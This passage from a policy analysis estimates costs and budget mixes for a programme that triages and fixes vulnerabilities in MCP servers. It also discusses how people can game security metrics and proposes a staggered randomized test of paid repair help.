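Assuming two flaws per server is pessimistic for flaws that a simple scan can detect, though a deeper review might find more. Kraishan's scanner produced 2.2 findings for each server it flagged, but many of these probably share a cause, and only about 2% of all servers had findings in more than one class. The 53 published vulnerabilities were in 45 servers, an average of 1.2 each.

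**False alarms.** The 64 false alarms are the difference between the 11.1% of servers that Kraishan's scanner flagged and the corrected 7.6%. The last column includes three hours to reject each one. Better scanners raise fewer false alarms but still overrate severity. In Anthropic's *glasswing initial update*, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the company's Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them real but only 62.4% high or critical, so a plan based on the model's ratings would overestimate the number of serious flaws by 60%.

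The table assumes that an engineer spends three hours confirming each flaw and, if the maintainer doesn't reply, one more hour warning users and the registry. With some maintainers not replying, the workload falls to 5.5 engineers, but only 82 of the 137 flaws get a patch. A programme that measured only its engineers' workload would seem to improve as more maintainers stopped replying.

**Faster growth.** By Bharti's count, the registry gained about 5,300 servers a month from May to July 2026. Some of these may have been older projects that registered late. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 GitHub repositories and found that the monthly number of new ones peaked in March 2026. But it included only repositories with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, and a repository created in May had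 little time to reach any of these by mid-June, so the filter may partly explain the peak.

AI could also speed up growth again. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If servers take less time to make, their number may no longer depend on how much free time people have.

The programme should hire enough engineers to handle more than an average month's findings. Three engineers at 47 findings each can handle 141, so a lasting 3% rise above the average of 137 would make the backlog grow indefinitely. A fourth engineer costs $144,000 a year at the rate used earlier and would let the programme handle about a third more than the average.

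Preventing flaws in new servers could save more than that. Missing logins and similar exposure make up about 90% of Kraishan's corrected high-severity figure. If safer defaults in the shared libraries removed two-thirds of these flaws from new servers, about 54 flaws a month would remain. That would save $250,000 a year in engineers' time if one engineer handles 47 findings a month, or $590,000 if each flaw takes eight hours. A library change that costs less than the amount saved should be among the first things the programme funds.

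### What $1 million buys

Published prices make it possible to compare the main options, though they measure different things.

| Spending | What $1 million buys | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bounties, at Google's marginal price of $17,100 | 58 extra high-severity finds | Triage, repair, release and upgrades |
| Audits, at OSTIF's average of $74,000 | 13 audits, with perhaps 54 serious flaws | Release and upgrades |
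| Project grants of $10,000 | 100 projects, with perhaps 139 new CVEs at GitHub's rate | Upgrades, and more repairs after the grant ends |
| Engineers, at $75 an hour | 6.9 years of work, enough to take about 1,670 flaws from triage to advisory | Maintainers' releases and upgrades |

Alpha-Omega's page lists the number of engineers and their projected output but not their pay, so the cost of an engineer is an assumption. If an engineer cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and management, the million dollars would buy four years of work, enough for about 960 flaws at the projected rate.

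The 58 finds are in Google's own products, which have very many users and paid staff to fix the flaws. The 1,670 flaws would be in small tools, and some would need a release from an inactive author. A grant also pays for training, which may prevent later flaws, but some of its 139 CVEs would have appeared without it. Google's price doesn't apply to a first bounty on a neglected tool.

Comparing the number of users protected is fairer. If the engineers work on tools with 100 users each, half the maintainers release the fix, and 40% of users upgrade, they would protect about 33,000 users. Thirteen audits of tools with 20,000 users each would protect 104,000 if every maintainer released the fixes and 40% of users upgraded. The engineers would protect more users only if the small tools averaged more than about 310 users each. Weighting by permissions would change the result again.

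### Three mixes

One division of the budget can't suit every tool, because different stages limit different groups of tools. The table (in thousands of dollars) divides an illustrative $1 million a year among three groups and reserves $50,000 for evaluation. The amounts are judgements that a programme should revise after its first year.

| Spending | Widely used | Small, with a maintainer | Abandoned |
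|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers for triage, patches and releases | 200 | 120 | 30 |
| Audits | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounties, including review | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Safer shared libraries | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Registry checks, warnings and block lists | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Adoption by a foundation | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 430 | 330 | 190 |

For **widely used tools**, repair time should come first, because popular projects attract more reports than their maintainers can handle. The programme shouldn't fund companies that can pay for their own repairs. Servers published by registered companies, which Stein classes as official, account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the study. The money should go to popular community tools instead, with audits only for those that can move money or run commands.

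If the backlog for these tools stays under a month, the programme should move money from engineers to audits and bounties, because finding vulnerabilities is then limiting progress more than fixing them. If maintainers ship fixes promptly but few users install them, it should pay for automatic updates that check each release.

For **small tools with a maintainer**, safer libraries come first, because one change reaches every new server that uses them. Engineers then scan the existing servers and send each author a tested patch. Bounties get only $10,000, enough to thank people who find a flaw by accident.

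The libraries should lose their place in the budget if new servers keep appearing with logins turned off, because that would mean authors are overriding the libraries' defaults. The registry could then refuse new listings with logins turned off unless the author gives a reason. Engineers should also stop sending patches to authors who rarely release them. If each patch costs $600 and authors release only 20% of them, each released fix costs $3,000, and a warning in the registry would probably protect more people for the same money.

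For abandoned tools, warnings, withdrawals and block lists should come first, because money spent on a patch is wasted if nobody can release it. The $60,000 for adoption would pay for 16 tools at the earlier estimate of $3,600 a year each. These should be tools with several hundred users and no good substitute.

The programme should first check whether the tool runs. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports a test of 400 local servers drawn at random from the JavaScript packages in a registry census. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client, while 37.5% never started and 13.3% lacked credentials. In a hand-picked set, 66.7% completed the exchange, so studies of well-known servers overstate how often servers work.

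A server that doesn't start should be labeled "retired" rather than assigned an engineer, although an old copy may still work on someone's machine. Assigning an engineer makes sense if the former owner lets a foundation publish one last release under the old name.

The $350,000 for engineers pays for about 2.4 people, who could take 49 flaws a month from triage to advisory. That is about a third of the 137 that arrive, so they will have to handle the highest-scoring flaws first and rely on warnings for the rest. If the safer libraries cut new flaws to 54 a month, the same people would nearly keep up.

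### What to measure, and how people game it

A programme needs a few numbers that its funders can use to judge whether users are safer, but people can improve each of these numbers without making anyone safer.

**Time to fix.** Among the 53 published MCP vulnerabilities, the ones maintainers fixed took 37.3 days on average, while the unfixed ones had been open for 92.3 days on average when data collection ended. An average that counts only completed fixes leaves out the unfixed flaws, so a team can improve it by giving up on hard ones. Sistany cites data from Verizon and the security company Qualys in which the median time to close a finding held at nine days, while the share of known-exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

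It is better to group reports by the month they arrived and publish the share with a released fix after 30, 90 and 180 days, counting every open report as unfixed. The programme should record the dates itself, because the official registry rewrites a server's publication date whenever its author releases a new version. Bharti's first analysis relied on that date and gave a plausible but wrong result.

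Sistany recommends measuring **remediation coverage**, the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. A flaw counts as identified once someone has confirmed it and removed duplicates, and as fixed only when it is gone from the released product, so a workaround doesn't count. The easiest way to raise this ratio is to scan less, because a team that scans half as many tools finds fewer flaws and appears to fix a larger share of them. Sistany therefore recommends publishing the scan's scope and settings beside the ratio, so that readers can see when the scan has shrunk.

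A team can lower the average age of its open reports by closing old ones as out of scope or by refusing new severe ones. The programme should therefore publish the number of reports closed without a fix alongside the average age, and have an outsider reread a random 20 of those reports each quarter. The list of confirmed, unfixed flaws needs tighter access controls than an ordinary issue tracker, because an attacker who stole it would not have to find the flaws. The programme can publish the totals and keep the entries private.

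The **share of installs on fixed versions** is the measure closest to the goal and the hardest to get right. Package stores count downloads, and Stein warns that these are installation events, not running copies. Download counts also omit cached copies and remote servers. Suppose 100 people keep an old version on their laptops, while five build machines download the fixed one every day. A 30-day month would show 150 downloads, all of the fixed version, although only 5 of the 105 copies have the fix.

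AI applications can record which version of a tool starts and report weekly totals without naming users. A publisher could still inflate its figures with automated installs, so the totals should count each machine only once. For remote servers, the programme has to test the live service again after each fix.

Reviewers can raise the share of valid reports by accepting weaker reports or by setting rules that deter newcomers. The programme should keep the same definition of a valid report all year and publish the number of valid reports as well as the share. If the share rises from 15% to 40% while valid reports fall from 15 a month to 4, the intake rules have become too strict.

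The best check on all of these is the random sample from the coverage rule, since nobody inside the programme chooses which tools go into it. If the share of sampled tools with a serious flaw doesn't fall over two years, good numbers elsewhere mean little. Small samples are noisy, however. Detecting a drop from 8% to 4% takes far more than 100 servers:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

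Here n is the number of tools in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold. The formula gives about 550 servers before and 550 after. At an hour each, the full sample costs $82,500, so a smaller programme would have to pool several years of samples.

### Test the programme by staggering it

Even a good trend doesn't show that the programme caused it. AI tools are improving, libraries are changing and vulnerability reports are rising everywhere, so comparing this year with last year would mix the effects of these changes with the programme's. Wang and colleagues had this difficulty when they studied Google's reward increase, even though they could compare it with two programmes whose rewards hadn't changed.

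A new programme has an advantage, because it can't help everyone at once and can let chance decide who goes first. A test of paid repair help might work like this:

1. Pick 240 maintained tools with a confirmed vulnerability, and leave out flaws that let strangers run commands or read private data. Those get help immediately.
2. Report every flaw privately on the same day, with the same disclosure deadline.
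3. Divide the tools at random into three groups of 80. Engineers help the first group from the start, the second after three months and the third after six.
4. After three months, compare the share of released fixes in the first group with the share in the other two.
5. After six months, take the flaws that were still open at month three, and compare the second group with the third.

By the same formula, groups of 80 are large enough to detect a rise in the fix rate from 20% to 40%. Helping one group would cost $48,000 at $600 a tool. If 32 tools in that group released a fix, 16 of them would have done so anyway, so each of the 16 additional fixes would cost $3,000. That is the figure to compare with other uses of the money, not the $1,500 average across all 32 fixes.

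A fix to one tool can spread to others that share its code or author, so the programme should put related tools in the same group. Someone who doesn't know which group a tool is in should check each released fix and, six months later, measure the share of users on the fixed version.

Other measures need a different unit of comparison. A safer library reaches all its users at once, so the programme could change the Python library first and compare new Python servers with new JavaScript ones, after checking that the two groups had similar flaw rates before the change. A ranking penalty moves users from one mail server to another, so penalising half the mail servers would also change the results for the other half. The registry should instead randomise whole categories, for example by ranking mail and calendar tools under the new rule while database tools keep the old one.

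The programme should write down in advance what result would make it move the money. For paid repairs, it might set a limit of $5,000 per additional fix in a tool with an average score. If the first group's figure were $9,000, the money planned for helping the third group would go to registry warnings instead.
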